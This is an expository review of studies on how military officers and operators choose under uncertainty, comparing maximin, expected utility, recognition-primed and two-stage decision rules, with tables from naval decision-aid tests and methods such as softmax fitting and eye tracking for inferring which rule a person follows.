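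In the simplest version there are two places, and the enemy is equally likely to be at either. If a drone over the first place reports a sighting, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.79

as the probability that the enemy is there. The commander then fires at the first place. The enemy is now dead with probability 0.59, alive at the first place with probability 0.20 and alive at the second with probability 0.21. However often the guns fire at the first place, the probability of success can't exceed 0.79, because the enemy may have been at the second place all along. A commander who weighs probabilities should soon stop firing and look again.

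Middlebrooks and Stankiewicz (2007), in *The Application of Models of Decision Making During Uncertainty to Simulations*, added thresholds for action. In one setting, the simulated commander fires once the probability that a living enemy is at a particular place reaches 0.75, and declares success once the probability of a kill reaches 0.90. One sighting is enough to reach that firing threshold. If the threshold were 0.89, the commander would need a second sighting at the same place, which would raise the probability to 0.93. Every action carries a penalty, and the penalty for declaring success while the enemy is alive is large.

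No people took part in either simulation, so neither can show how close officers come to the ideal. Middlebrooks and Stankiewicz meant the ideal as a benchmark for later comparisons with people, and state that they did not intend it as a model of human thinking. An officer who keeps shelling the first place may have the probabilities wrong, or may have them right and be too ready to fire. Such a comparison could separate these two faults, and asking for the officer's probabilities after each report would help.

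### The strike timing aid

Designers had built the same view into naval decision aids decades earlier. From 1974, the US Office of Naval Research explored computer aids for task force commanders and their staffs, and the company Analytics developed one for choosing when to launch an air strike from a carrier. The aid took in forecasts of the weather, the available aircraft and the enemy's defences, and projected the losses on both sides for each launch time. It then multiplied the expected losses of each type of unit by that type's value and added up the results. For example, a destroyed ground target earned 5 points and a destroyed anti-aircraft gun earned 1.

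The designers called this total an expected utility. It gives different values to different kinds of unit, but the tenth aircraft lost counts as much as the first, so in that respect it is closer to expected value.

In January 1980, Siegel and Madden reported a test with 60 people in *Evaluations of Operational Decision Aids*. Thirty had naval flying experience and averaged more than nine years in aviation, and the other 30 were midshipmen without naval flying experience. Each person ranked six possible launch times in each of eight problems. Everyone had the forecasts of weather and forces, but some saw more of the aid's output than others. The test did not require anyone to accept or reject a recommendation.

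Siegel and Madden scored each choice by its regret, here the gap in points between the chosen time and the time that the aid rated best:

| Output shown in addition to the forecasts | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Projected losses and expected utility, with uncertainty bands | 0.51 |
| Projected losses and expected utility, without bands | 0.97 |
| Projected losses only | 1.09 |
| Expected utility only | 1.58 |
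| None | 5.57 |

Only the group without any output differed significantly from the others. Experience made little difference. The flyers' mean regret was 1.64 and the midshipmen's was 2.23, a gap that could be due to chance.

The best evidence for this view is that people who saw projected losses but no total chose about as well as those who saw the total. Their training had included the point value of each unit, so they may have weighed the losses roughly as the aid did.

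A statistical analysis of the rankings suggests that many people used a simpler method, typically relying on one or two items, such as the weather at the target or the enemy's air defences. Even among people with the full aid, the displayed information explained only 54 per cent of the variation in rankings. If good weather usually goes with a good result, a person can watch the weather, ignore most of the losses and still score well.

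The unaided group's high regret is also weak evidence that people follow some other rule. Its members were not shown projected losses, so they would have had to work out the air battle in their heads. They may have weighed the outcomes sensibly but forecast them badly.

The regret score also uses the aid's own total as the standard, so it measures how well people reproduced the aid's answer. Siegel and Madden also compared people's choices with those of a panel of four naval officers. By this second standard, the overall effect of the aid was not statistically significant, but they concluded that the aid made decisions five times as valid. That figure is based on an average of two sets of correlations with the panel's choices, one of which leaves out two of the eight problems. Over all eight, the correlation was 0.39 with the full aid and 0.27 without it, or about 15 and 7 per cent of the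 variation, so the improvement is closer to a factor of two.

In the two problems left out, the panel wanted to strike early, although the aid rated the early times poorly. Many enemy aircraft were parked on the ground, and intelligence warned of an imminent attack. The officers thought a pre-emptive strike was worth the extra losses, but the aid's calculation did not include the attack it might prevent. Their choice looks like planning against the worst case, but they could equally have been averaging over the possible outcomes more fully than the aid did, by including consequences missing from its calculation.

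A problem that Siegel and Madden call typical shows another limit of the test. Launching at noon had the highest expected utility, 43.89, with an uncertainty band from 9.00 to 69.75. Launching at 2 p.m. had the lowest, 25.16, with a band reaching down to −25.58. Noon also had the highest lower bound, so a person who considered only how badly each strike might go would have chosen the same time as the aid.

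### Intelligence analysts and the OPINT aid

OPINT, a general-purpose aid from the firm Decisions and Designs, relied on its user for both the probabilities and the values, so it could show whether people accept what follows from their own judgements. Christen and Samet (1980), in *Empirical Evaluation of a Decision-Analytic Aid*, tested it on 24 reserve naval intelligence officers who averaged almost ten years' experience in analysis. Twelve used the aid and twelve did not.

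Each officer worked through two scenarios, one set in Yugoslavia after President Tito's death and one in an imaginary country. The enemy intended to attack in only one of them. After each of five intelligence summaries, the officer recommended one of four levels of alert.

The aided officers first estimated the probability of an attack from the background information. They then scored how much they would regret each level of alert if an attack came and if none came. After every summary, they estimated how likely its contents would be in either case. OPINT revised the probability of attack by Bayes' rule, averaged the regrets by probability and recommended the alert with the lowest average. The unaided officers gave their regrets only at the end. The mean scores, where a higher number is worse, were:

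| Mean regret | No alert | Military vigilance | Simple alert | Reinforced alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aided, attack | 94.1 | 59.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| Aided, no attack | 5.8 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 27.6 |
| Unaided, attack | 100.0 | 74.6 | 35.3 | 7.9 |
| Unaided, no attack | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 7.9 |

Given the aided officers' average scores, a reinforced alert is the best choice once the chance of attack exceeds about 0.35. Their average estimate of that chance was already about 0.4 before they read the first summary. This helps to explain why OPINT recommended a reinforced alert so often, in 48 of 60 decisions when an attack was coming and in 27 of 60 when it was not.

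Christen and Samet counted only a reinforced alert as correct before an attack, and only "no alert" as correct otherwise. When an attack was coming, the aided officers were right in 67 per cent of decisions and the unaided officers in 20 per cent. When none was coming, the aided officers were right in 10 per cent and the unaided in 40 per cent, though this difference was not statistically significant. The aid thus made officers more willing to order a high alert, which helped when an attack was coming and may have hurt when none was. Part of the effect may come from time spent thinking, since an aided session took about four hours and an unaided one about an hour and a half.

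The scoring does not test expected utility either. If the chance of attack is 10 per cent, military vigilance has the lowest average regret on the aided officers' figures, but Christen and Samet would have marked it wrong whatever happened.

Unlike the strike timing test, this one also measured how officers responded to a machine's recommendations. The aided officers accepted at least two thirds of OPINT's recommendations. When they overrode the aid, they mostly chose a lower alert. They would have done better by following it, because the aid was right in 51.6 per cent of decisions and the officers were right in 38.4 per cent.

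Some of the agreement came from the procedure. Before the first summary, the experimenter showed each officer which alert OPINT would favour at every probability of attack. Most officers found that this pattern matched their preferences. For the few who disliked it, the regrets or their weights were adjusted until the pattern came closer to their intuition. For those officers, the utilities had already been fitted to the choices they were supposed to predict.

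The unaided officers are a better guide to how people decide on their own, because nobody showed them an average before they chose. Their mean regret was higher for "no alert" than for military vigilance whether or not an attack came, yet they recommended "no alert" in 40 per cent of decisions when no attack was coming. A reinforced alert has the lowest average regret once the chance of attack exceeds about 0.19, but they recommended it in only 20 per cent of decisions when an attack was coming. Individual officers may have been more consistent than these group averages suggest, and none stated a probability.

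The same figures fit maximin even less well. A reinforced alert has a worst-case regret of 7.9, against at least 35.3 for any other level, so a worst-case planner with these regrets would have recommended it every time. The unaided officers chose one of the two higher alerts in 67 per cent of decisions when an attack was coming and in 8 per cent when it was not. They responded to intelligence about the likelihood of an attack, but they ordered lower alerts than their own stated regrets would justify.

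## The view that operators follow no single rule

Neither maximin nor expected utility easily explains the alerts that the unaided officers ordered in Christen and Samet's test. The officers may have applied one of these rules badly. Or people may not use the same rule for every decision, and may instead choose differently depending on their experience, the time available and their goals. Some researchers think experts recognise a situation and test a single plan. Others think people discard unacceptable options before weighing the rest, or judge a plan by its chance of reaching a goal.

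### Recognising the situation and testing one plan

*Strategies of Decision Making* (Klein, 1989) reports on more than 150 experienced decision makers, including tank platoon leaders, battle commanders and fire commanders, and 450 of their decisions. Klein found that they hardly ever compared two options.

In Klein's account, an expert first recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows which goals are realistic, what to watch for and what people usually do. The expert then imagines carrying out the usual action. If something would go wrong, the expert changes the plan, and if no change helps, tries the next most usual action. The expert accepts the first plan that should work. Psychologists call this satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Klein named the whole process a recognition-primed decision.

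One of Klein's examples comes from a five-hour exercise by an army brigade's planning staff. The operations officer wanted to mine a road where it narrowed in a wood. Colleagues objected that nobody could direct artillery fire there, and that the mines someone suggested instead would not work among trees. The officer considered open ground only after these objections. Klein's team counted 27 decisions in the exercise. About 20 took less than a minute, and only one showed any sign that the staff had compared options.

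An operator who decides like this may think of the mountain road first, imagine the drive, expect to lose five trucks at most and send the convoy. The choice is the same as under maximin, but the operator has not compared worst cases. If earlier convoys had usually taken the coast, the operator might have thought of the coast first and accepted it in the same way.

The account explains more about how plans come up for consideration than about the standard they have to meet. Someone who imagines the coastal drive will probably think of a heavy enemy presence, but that does not settle whether a 10 per cent chance of losing 12 trucks is reason enough to reject the road. Maximin and expected value differ on that question. An observer could also miss a comparison that an expert makes in a few seconds. Klein concedes that recognition cannot guarantee the best plan, and that this matters especially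 when a commander has to anticipate an opponent and prepare for the worst case.

Kobus, Proctor and colleagues (2000), in *Decision-Making in a Dynamic Environment*, timed 52 US Marines as they made a decision of this kind. Each Marine played a battalion commander at a laptop that simulated a command post, with a map, radio traffic and reports from scouts. The enemy turned up where friendly troops were supposed to be. The Marine had to mark the most important location on the map, choose a plan and write the orders. The researchers split the group at 90 days of command-post experience:

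| | More experienced | Less experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until the final choice of key location | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Minutes from then until starting the orders | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| Plans that matched the published solution | 87% | 48% |

The experienced Marines took longer to assess the situation and then chose faster, as the police officers with military experience did in the study by Shortland and colleagues. When the scenario began with old and vague intelligence, the experienced Marines took 8.4 minutes to get from the final location to finished orders, compared with 17.7 minutes for the less experienced group. When it began with better intelligence, the two groups took about the same time.

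These times fit Klein's claim that experts put most of their effort into understanding the situation. They do not show which rule the Marines used, because someone who spent the first 12 minutes estimating probabilities, or working out the worst the enemy could do, would also have chosen quickly afterwards. The Marines also made their own plans and did not have to judge a machine's recommendation.

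### How officers deal with different kinds of doubt

A person may also use different methods for different kinds of uncertainty. *Coping with Uncertainty* (Lipshitz and Strauss, 1997) draws on accounts by 102 officers at the Israeli army's staff college, each describing a decision they had made under uncertainty. The officers wrote before their course on decision-making began, so that its theories would not influence what they wrote.

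The researchers counted as uncertainty any doubt that blocks or delays action. They found three sources of it: the officer lacked information, could not make sense of the situation, or saw no clear difference between the options. They also found five ways of coping. Officers reduced the uncertainty, for instance by collecting information or asking for advice. They filled gaps with assumptions that they could withdraw later. They forestalled trouble by preparing for what might go wrong. They weighed pros and cons, or they suppressed the doubt by ignoring it, trusting a hunch or taking a gamble. The table gives the percentage of cases in which officers used each method, out of 122 in all:

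| Way of coping | Missing information | Poor understanding | Options hard to separate | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing uncertainty | 19 | 37 | 9 | 25 |
| Making assumptions | 33 | 24 | 6 | 22 |
| Forestalling | 22 | 24 | 22 | 23 |
| Weighing pros and cons | 11 | 7 | 47 | 19 |
| Suppressing doubt | 14 | 7 | 16 | 11 |

Weighing the options against each other was common only when they seemed evenly matched. None of the officers described putting a number on the uncertainty, though an officer can respond to probabilities without writing them down. Officers prepared for bad outcomes about equally often, whatever kind of doubt they faced. As with the Swedish naval officers, preparing for the worst is compatible with any rule for choosing a plan.

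Officers who fill a gap in their information with an assumption may assume the worst or the best. Lipshitz and Strauss cite a 1987 study of fighter pilots by Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre. When the sensors confirmed a threat but could not identify it, the pilots assumed the worst, reasoning that an unknown system was probably new and more dangerous. When the sensors could not confirm a threat, the pilots tended to assume there was none, because evading it would expose them to other, known threats. The same pilot could therefore assume the worst or the best, depending on what the sensors had detected. A pilot who weighed the probabilities might also have made both choices.

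The Israeli officers chose which decision to describe and wrote about it from memory for an instructor. Their accounts are better evidence of how officers understand their decisions than of how they made them. The accounts may also leave out doubts the officers ignored, since few people like to report doing so. They describe the officers' own decisions rather than their responses to an aid.

### Dropping options, then weighing the rest

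The political scientist Alex Mintz developed poliheuristic theory, in which people choose in two stages. They first drop every option that fails on a vital point, however good it is otherwise. They then compare the rest, either by something like expected utility or by picking the best on the most important point. The name combines the Greek for "many" with "heuristic", a mental shortcut. Mintz originally applied the theory to foreign policy, where the vital point is usually political. For example, a leader will not consider a plan that voters would not forgive, even if the generals recommend it.

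In the convoy example, suppose an operator rules out any road with too high a chance of losing ten or more trucks, and then takes the road with the lower average loss. The chance is 10 per cent on the coast and zero on the mountain. An operator who tolerates a chance of up to 15 per cent keeps both roads and takes the coast. An operator who tolerates only 5 per cent drops the coast and takes the mountain. One looks like a person who maximises expected value and the other like a worst-case planner, but they follow the same procedure with different cut-offs. (Designers can build these two steps into an aid as a floor rule, whether or not operators think this way.)

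Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues, in *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty*, tested the theory on 50 officers at the US National Defense University, most of them lieutenant colonels and colonels, and on 46 undergraduates. Each person chose between three technologies against terrorism and doing nothing. A screen hid twelve ratings, from −10 to 10, which the person could open one at a time:

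| | Border sensors | Environmental monitors | Equipment for local responders | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military rating | 4 | 1 | 7 | −8 |
| Economic rating | −4 | −8 | 3 | 10 |
| Political rating | 5 | 9 | −5 | 8 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Officers who chose it | 30 | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| Students who chose it | 15 | 3 | 12 | 16 |

Doing nothing had the highest total, but only four officers chose it. Two-stage choice can explain why most preferred the border sensors. An officer who rejects any option with a negative military or political rating is left with the sensors and the monitors, and the sensors have the higher total. But the sensors' worst rating, −4, is also less bad than any other option's worst rating, so a cautious officer who compared only the worst ratings would choose them too. An officer who added up the ratings but counted the military and political ones twice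 would also choose the sensors, which would score 14, compared with 12 for the monitors, 10 for doing nothing and 7 for the local equipment. Because the ratings describe three different considerations rather than three possible outcomes, the choice also reveals little about attitudes to risk.

The order in which people opened the ratings gives some further evidence. Officers opened an average of 9.0 of the twelve ratings, and students opened 11.3. The researchers classified 82 per cent of the officers and 60 per cent of the students as satisficing. Some participants, 36 per cent of the officers and 15 per cent of the students, looked at some options much more closely than others, as people would if they dropped options early. The officers' behaviour therefore fits the theory better than the students' does, and experiments on students may exaggerate how thoroughly operators compare their options.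 But an uneven search is only indirect evidence of a cut-off, because people in a hurry also leave ratings unopened, and the instructions warned against taking too long.

The experiment also varied how the instructions described the odds. Some officers read that there was a 90 per cent chance that Congress would fund at least one technology, while others read the equivalent statement that there was a 10 per cent chance that it would fund none. The researchers used the importance each officer gave to each type of rating to work out which option that officer should have preferred. Officers chose that option 38 per cent of the time with the positive wording and 11 per cent of the time with the negative wording. Someone who consistently maximised expected utility would not react to wording alone. But the negative version also mentioned a weak economy and the cost of the war in Iraq, so officers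 may have been responding to that information.

Other instructions described the technologies as either highly certain or highly uncertain to work. By the same standard, officers chose correctly 36 per cent of the time under high certainty and 13 per cent under high uncertainty. If doing nothing counts as the correct choice for everyone, the figures are 0 and 14 per cent. The general conclusion of Vedlitz and colleagues that uncertainty led to better choices therefore holds for the officers only under the second definition.

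### Judging a plan by its chance of reaching a goal

A commander usually has a mission, and a plan that almost achieves it may be worth little. Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, proposed that military decision makers judge outcomes against an aspiration level (success in the mission) and an avoidance level (catastrophic defeat). People should take gambles that could lift them to either level from below, and avoid gambles that could drop them to or below it.

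In the first of their four studies, officers at three US Army posts chose between a sure result and an even gamble in short scenarios of a war in Germany. The researchers analysed the answers of 54 officers:

| Situation | Sure option | Even gamble | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking, 60 km from a border whose capture wins the war | Gain 30 km | Reach the border or gain nothing | 33 |
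| On the border, with the enemy asking for peace | Gain 30 km | Gain 60 km or nothing | 21 |
| Defending, 60 km from ports whose loss loses the war | Give up 30 km | Hold the line or lose the ports | 15 |
| Ports lost and surrender near | Surrender | Regain the ports or risk defeat and retaliation | 47 |

Maximin favours the sure option in all four situations, but most officers rejected that option in two of them. In the first three situations, the options have the same average gain or loss in kilometres, so that average doesn't favour either choice. The goal explains the choices better, because only the gamble can win the war in the first situation, and only giving up ground is sure to prevent defeat in the third.

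The results for attacking forces are fairly weak, since a majority of 33 out of 54 could be due to chance. Of the 34 officers who took the gamble in only one of the two attacking situations, 23 changed in the direction the researchers predicted. The results for defending forces are much clearer, but some officers may have counterattacked in the last situation because they would not surrender on any terms.

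Expected utility is consistent with all four majorities if utility rises sharply at the point where the war is won or lost. This account is therefore close to the view that operators weigh outcomes by probability. It adds that the mission determines where utility rises sharply, so the same person may be bold on one mission and cautious on the next.

In the convoy example, if the forward base needs 17 trucks, only the coast convoy can deliver them, with a probability of 0.9, because the mountain convoy always loses at least four of its 20 trucks. If the base needs only 15, the mountain convoy is certain to deliver them, and the coast convoy's probability is still 0.9. An operator who maximises the chance of success would therefore switch from the coast road to the mountain road, although the losses on each road have not changed. In practice, operators may use a looser standard. Officers told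 Leddo and colleagues that they looked for plans with at least a 70 to 80 per cent chance of success, and the coast road meets that standard in both cases.

A second study gave 32 officers a much fuller scenario, in which their division was surrounded and a fresh enemy tank army might be approaching. According to the briefing, an attack had an 80 per cent chance of success without the tank army and a 10 to 20 per cent chance with it. An officer who wanted a 70 per cent chance of success should therefore have attacked only if the chance of the tank army arriving was below about 15 per cent. Army officers often say they are trained to assume the worst when they cannot settle such a question.

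The briefing given to half of the officers suggested that the tank army would go elsewhere, but later messages showed that it had come. Among those who missed this in the messages, 80 per cent chose to attack, so most of them were not planning for the worst. They may have trusted the briefing and had no doubts to make them cautious. Even among those who noticed that the tank army had come, a third attacked.

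The fourth study used this version again to test two aids. One displayed intelligence about enemy units. The other was a wargame that projected how far the front would move and how many casualties each side would suffer under any plan the user entered. Some officers worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one operations officer and one intelligence officer. The samples were small, with nine individuals or nine pairs in each condition.

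The aids helped individuals assess the situation more accurately. Pairs with the aids tended to recommend risky plans that were unlikely to succeed against the forces actually present, and the accuracy of their assessments did not account for this. This tendency fits the idea that people gamble when they are short of their goal, because the division's mission was to attack and a defence would not have achieved it. But that idea does not explain why the aids had this effect on pairs. The wargame projected results but did not recommend a plan, so the officers were not accepting or overriding a machine's advice.

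### Saying in advance which rule people will use

A theory that allows every rule predicts very little, because no choice could count against it. If an operator takes the mountain road, a supporter of this view can say that the road was familiar, that the coast road failed a cut-off or that the base needed only 15 trucks. If the operator takes the coast road, the supporter can give the same explanations with the details changed.

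Supporters of this view can answer critics by predicting which conditions lead operators to choose in which way. Klein, for example, expected experience, time pressure and changing conditions to make people compare options less. He expected more comparison when the data are abstract, when people must justify the choice or settle a conflict, and when they need the best possible answer. Lipshitz and Strauss found a pattern and offered the decision process they built from it as a hypothesis. The pattern could serve the same purpose as Klein's predictions if researchers tested it on new officers.

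Poliheuristic theory also makes a prediction of this kind, and the officers did not bear it out. When a decision becomes harder, people should compare all the options on one point at a time, because that takes less effort than studying each option in full. Vedlitz and colleagues measured this with an index:

I = (a − d) / (a + d)

Here a is the number of times a person moved to another rating of the same option, and d is the number of times the person moved to another option's rating on the same point. The index runs from −1, when a person only compares options point by point, to 1, when a person only studies one option at a time. The students behaved roughly as predicted, averaging 0.42 when the technologies were certain to work and −0.01 when they were uncertain. The officers did the opposite, averaging −0.17 when the technologies were certain to work and 0.42 when they were uncertain.

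The researchers suggested that uncertainty made the officers look for more information about each technology. However, the officers opened slightly fewer ratings under uncertainty, an average of 8.96 compared with 9.12 under certainty. When 33 officers took the test again several months later, the pattern reversed, and the values were 0.33 under certainty and −0.04 under uncertainty. The researchers described this as a return to more typical behaviour. The objection is to this kind of explanation, made after each result appears, though the second test was weak because one of its four groups had only five officers.

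Leddo and colleagues stated their predictions before they collected any answers, and the majority gave the predicted answer in all four situations. Their account has the best predictive record of the three, but it is also the easiest to reconcile with expected utility.

Two-stage choice could be tested more sharply if the convoy had a third road. Suppose the convoy would lose 2, 4 or 8 trucks on a forest track under a light, medium or heavy enemy presence, an average of 3. An operator who refuses any chance of losing ten trucks, and otherwise goes by the average, would take the track. An operator following expected value would still take the coast road, and one following maximin would still take the mountain road. Choosing the track would not by itself rule out expected utility, which also favours the track if harm grows with the square of the loss.

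## How choices can reveal which rule a person uses

An operator's decision to send the convoy over the mountain fits several explanations. Maximin leads to that choice, but so does expected utility if harm grows faster than the square of the loss, and so does comparing average losses if the operator puts the chance of a heavy presence above about 0.27 instead of at 0.1. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to observe more choices, selected so that the rules lead to different decisions.

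### Choices on which the rules disagree

Suppose new intelligence cuts the chance of a heavy presence to 0.01, with 0.77 for light and 0.22 for medium. Maximin still selects the mountain, because the coastal convoy could still lose 12 trucks. An operator for whom harm grows with the cube of the loss now takes the coast, where the expected harm is 24.0 units, compared with 64.6 for the mountain. A pessimistic estimate of the chance of a heavy presence becomes a poor explanation for taking the mountain, since an operator who minimizes average losses would have to think a heavy presence about 27 times as likely as the staff do.

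The more steeply harm rises with losses, the smaller the probability of a heavy presence must be before an expected-utility maximiser switches to the coast. If harm grew with the fifth power of the loss, the operator would stay with the mountain at 0.01 but switch to the coast at 0.001. If the base needs ten trucks and nothing else matters, an expected-utility maximiser never switches, because the mountain is certain to deliver them and any chance of a heavy presence is a reason to avoid the coast. To tell this operator from a worst-case planner, the researcher has to change the losses as well as the probabilities.

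The four choice pairs below do both. In every pair, the mountain convoy loses 4 trucks under a light or medium presence and 5 under a heavy one, and the coastal convoy loses 1 under a light presence and 3 under a medium one.

| Pair | Chance of light, medium, heavy | Coastal loss under a heavy presence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 12 |
| B | 0.77, 0.22, 0.01 | 12 |
| C | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 7 |
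| D | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 9 |

Six rules then predict six different sets of answers:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Coast | Coast | Coast | Coast |
| Expected utility, harm growing with the cube | Mountain | Coast | Coast | Mountain |
| Floor rule, at most a 5% chance of losing ten or more trucks | Mountain | Coast | Coast | Coast |
| Hurwicz's rule, pessimism weight 0.4 | Mountain | Mountain | Coast | Coast |
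| Minimax regret | Mountain | Mountain | Coast | Mountain |
| Maximin | Mountain | Mountain | Mountain | Mountain |

Pair A, the original choice, rules out only expected value. Pair B separates the rules that use probabilities from those that do not, and pair C separates maximin from everything else in the table. But each row holds only for the setting listed in it. With a pessimism weight of 0.5 instead of 0.4, Hurwicz's rule gives the same four answers as minimax regret. The operator who needs ten trucks takes the mountain in A and B and has no preference in C and D, so his answers could match any of the last three rows.

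A single choice can also separate several rules if it offers enough options. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, give an example with two possible states of unknown probability, where higher numbers are better:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | Maximax (highest best outcome) |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Maximin safety |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | Minimax regret |
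| 4 | 4 | 4 | Maximin |

Maximin safety, their own rule, compares an option with the worst one available in each state and favours the option whose smallest margin is largest. The example works only while people have no idea of the probabilities. Someone who goes by averages would choose option 1 if the chance of state 1 were below 0.6, option 2 if it were between 0.6 and two thirds, and option 4 if it were higher. Option 3 is never the best on average.

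Under maximin safety, adding an option that nobody should want can change the choice among the others. Gulko and Leung cite an experiment in which 36 per cent of 106 people took a good pen instead of six dollars. When another 115 people could also choose an uglier pen, 46 per cent took the good one. The difference could be due to chance in samples of this size, but Gulko and Leung cite many other studies with the same pattern. A researcher who compares answers across choice pairs should therefore keep the same roads on the screen throughout.

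### Allowing for mistakes

People misread tables and change their minds, so a researcher cannot reliably identify a person's rule by finding the row that matches their choices. Four choices between two roads allow 16 patterns of answers, and six of them fit a rule in the table exactly, so someone who tossed a coin for each choice would have a 37.5 per cent chance of matching one of those rules.

The usual remedy is to assume that people mostly choose the option their rule scores higher, but make more mistakes when the scores are close. The softmax rule expresses this as a probability:

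P(mountain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × (score of mountain − score of coast)))

The number λ measures how sensitive the person is to the difference between the options' scores. At λ = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and at very high values the person nearly always picks the option with the higher score. The researcher multiplies the probabilities of all the choices the person made to get the likelihood of those choices under the rule, repeats this for each candidate rule, and prefers the rule with the highest likelihood.

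The score can itself contain an unknown weight. One common version mixes the worst outcome with the average:

score = α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (expected value)

Here α is the maximin weight. At α = 0 the score is expected value, and at α = 1 it is maximin. Hurwicz's pessimism weight instead sets the worst outcome against the best one, but researchers can estimate either weight by finding the value that makes the observed choices most likely.

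Suppose an operator takes the mountain in pairs A, B and D and the coast in pair C. With λ set at 1 for each truck of difference, the probabilities of these answers are:

| Maximin weight | A: mountain | B: mountain | C: coast | D: mountain | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.117 |

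The answers are over 60 times as likely with a weight of 0.3 as with a weight of zero, so expected value explains this operator's choices poorly. They are only 1.5 times as likely with a weight of 0.3 as with pure maximin, because an operator using maximin would give the same answers after a single slip in pair C. If the operator gave the same four answers ten times, the second ratio would grow to about 70. Even then, the researcher could not exclude minimax regret, which predicts the same answers.

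Repeating the choices does not help if the person has no single rule. An operator who follows expected value half the time and maximin the other half chooses the mountain half the time in every pair. The softmax model fits these choices best with λ at zero, so an operator who follows two clear rules looks like one who guesses. A researcher can look for such mixtures by checking whether the answers depend on the time available or the mission, as the view that operators follow no single rule would predict.

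Answers can also reflect a misunderstanding of the question. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) reports that people's choices in laboratory experiments on ambiguity partly reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem. Further explanation moved their choices towards what models of ambiguity aversion predict. A weight estimated from people's first answers may therefore differ from one estimated after further explanation.

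Changing one feature at a time gives a stricter test than fitting a weight. Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, did this for the priority heuristic, a proposed rule for choosing between gambles. A person who follows it first compares the worst outcomes, goes on to their probabilities if the worst outcomes do not settle the matter, and then considers the best outcomes. Fiedler varied the three features independently. The worst outcomes did affect people's choices, but the results gave no support to the heuristic. People can thus care about the worst outcome without using it as the first step of a fixed procedure. (Tests that vary an aid's accuracy apply the same method to overrides.)

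### What people look at before they choose

Two people can make the same choice after studying different information. Process tracing records what they look at before choosing. In the Mouselab method, the screen hides each figure behind a box that opens only while the person holds the pointer over it. Eye trackers record where people look without hiding anything. A strict worst-case planner would have no reason to open the boxes with the best outcomes or the probabilities, whereas a person who weighs outcomes by probability needs nearly all the boxes.

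The weights that researchers estimate from people's choices are related to where those people direct their attention. *Prospect theory* is a family of models in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and do not weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018) reports that people whose choices implied a stronger aversion to losses also gave losses relatively more attention, and that those whose choices were less sensitive to probability looked less at the probabilities. In a second experiment, steering people's attention towards losses or gains changed their estimated aversion to losses. An operator's apparent pessimism could therefore come partly from the display. For example, printing the worst loss in red might increase the weight that a researcher estimates for losses.

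The set of gambles people see can also affect how they choose. In the eye-tracking experiment of *Do people exploit risk–reward structures to simplify information processing in risky choice*, some participants saw gambles whose payoffs and probabilities were negatively correlated, so that large payoffs tended to be unlikely. On trials that called for the best choice instead of a fast one, these participants decided sooner and departed further from expected value than participants who saw other sets. They may have learned to infer one figure from the other. An operator who has learned that heavy losses are usually rare might likewise stop reading the probabilities but still take them into account, estimating them from the size of the losses.

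### Choosing for oneself and for someone else

One experiment combines most of these methods. It is also relevant to operators because an officer who sends out a convoy usually takes risks on behalf of other people. In *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking*, Ogawa, Ueshima and colleagues (2018) asked 60 students at Hokkaido University to choose between two lotteries at a time. Each student made 36 choices for themselves and 36 for an anonymous student who would receive the winnings. Every lottery had three equally likely sums of money, hidden behind boxes labelled low, medium and high. The students had 30 seconds for each choice, and nobody recommended an answer.

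Ogawa and colleagues used a softmax rule to fit each student's maximin weight, separately for choices about the student's own money and about another person's. The average weight was clearly above zero for both. The difference between the two averages was well within what chance would produce, so judging by their choices alone, the students were about equally cautious in both cases.

The students tended to open the low boxes first whether they were choosing for themselves or for another student, but this preference was weaker when they chose for the other student. They also spent longer on the lottery with the better minimum as the gap between the two minimums grew, but only when choosing for themselves. They decided faster for the other student, taking 8.4 seconds on average compared with 9.5 for themselves.

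Unlike the average student, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about sympathy for unfortunate people gave the minimum more weight when choosing for the other student than for themselves, and looked at the low boxes more often. The correlation between questionnaire scores and the weights was 0.36, so sympathy accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in the weights.

A second experiment put 24 other students in a brain scanner and gave them five seconds for each choice. The main choice results were the same. In the 17 students whose eye movements the researchers could record, the bias towards the lottery with the better minimum again appeared only when they chose for themselves. Activity in a brain region associated with taking another person's perspective varied with the gap between the minimums when participants chose for themselves, and with the gap between the averages when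 they chose for someone else. But activity in a different region, associated with emotion, varied with the minimums when they chose for others. Ogawa and colleagues suggest that the two processes combined, which could explain why participants made similar choices for themselves and others.

The maximin weight is weaker evidence of worst-case planning than its name suggests. Every outcome had a probability of one third, so the experiment had no choice like pair B, where the worst case becomes very unlikely. A student who maximized expected utility and strongly disliked low payments would also have received a positive weight. The model also limits the weight to between 0 and 1. If the fitting procedure enforced that limit, random errors could raise the estimate above zero for a student who ignored the minimum, but not lower it below zero, which would make a positive average more likely.

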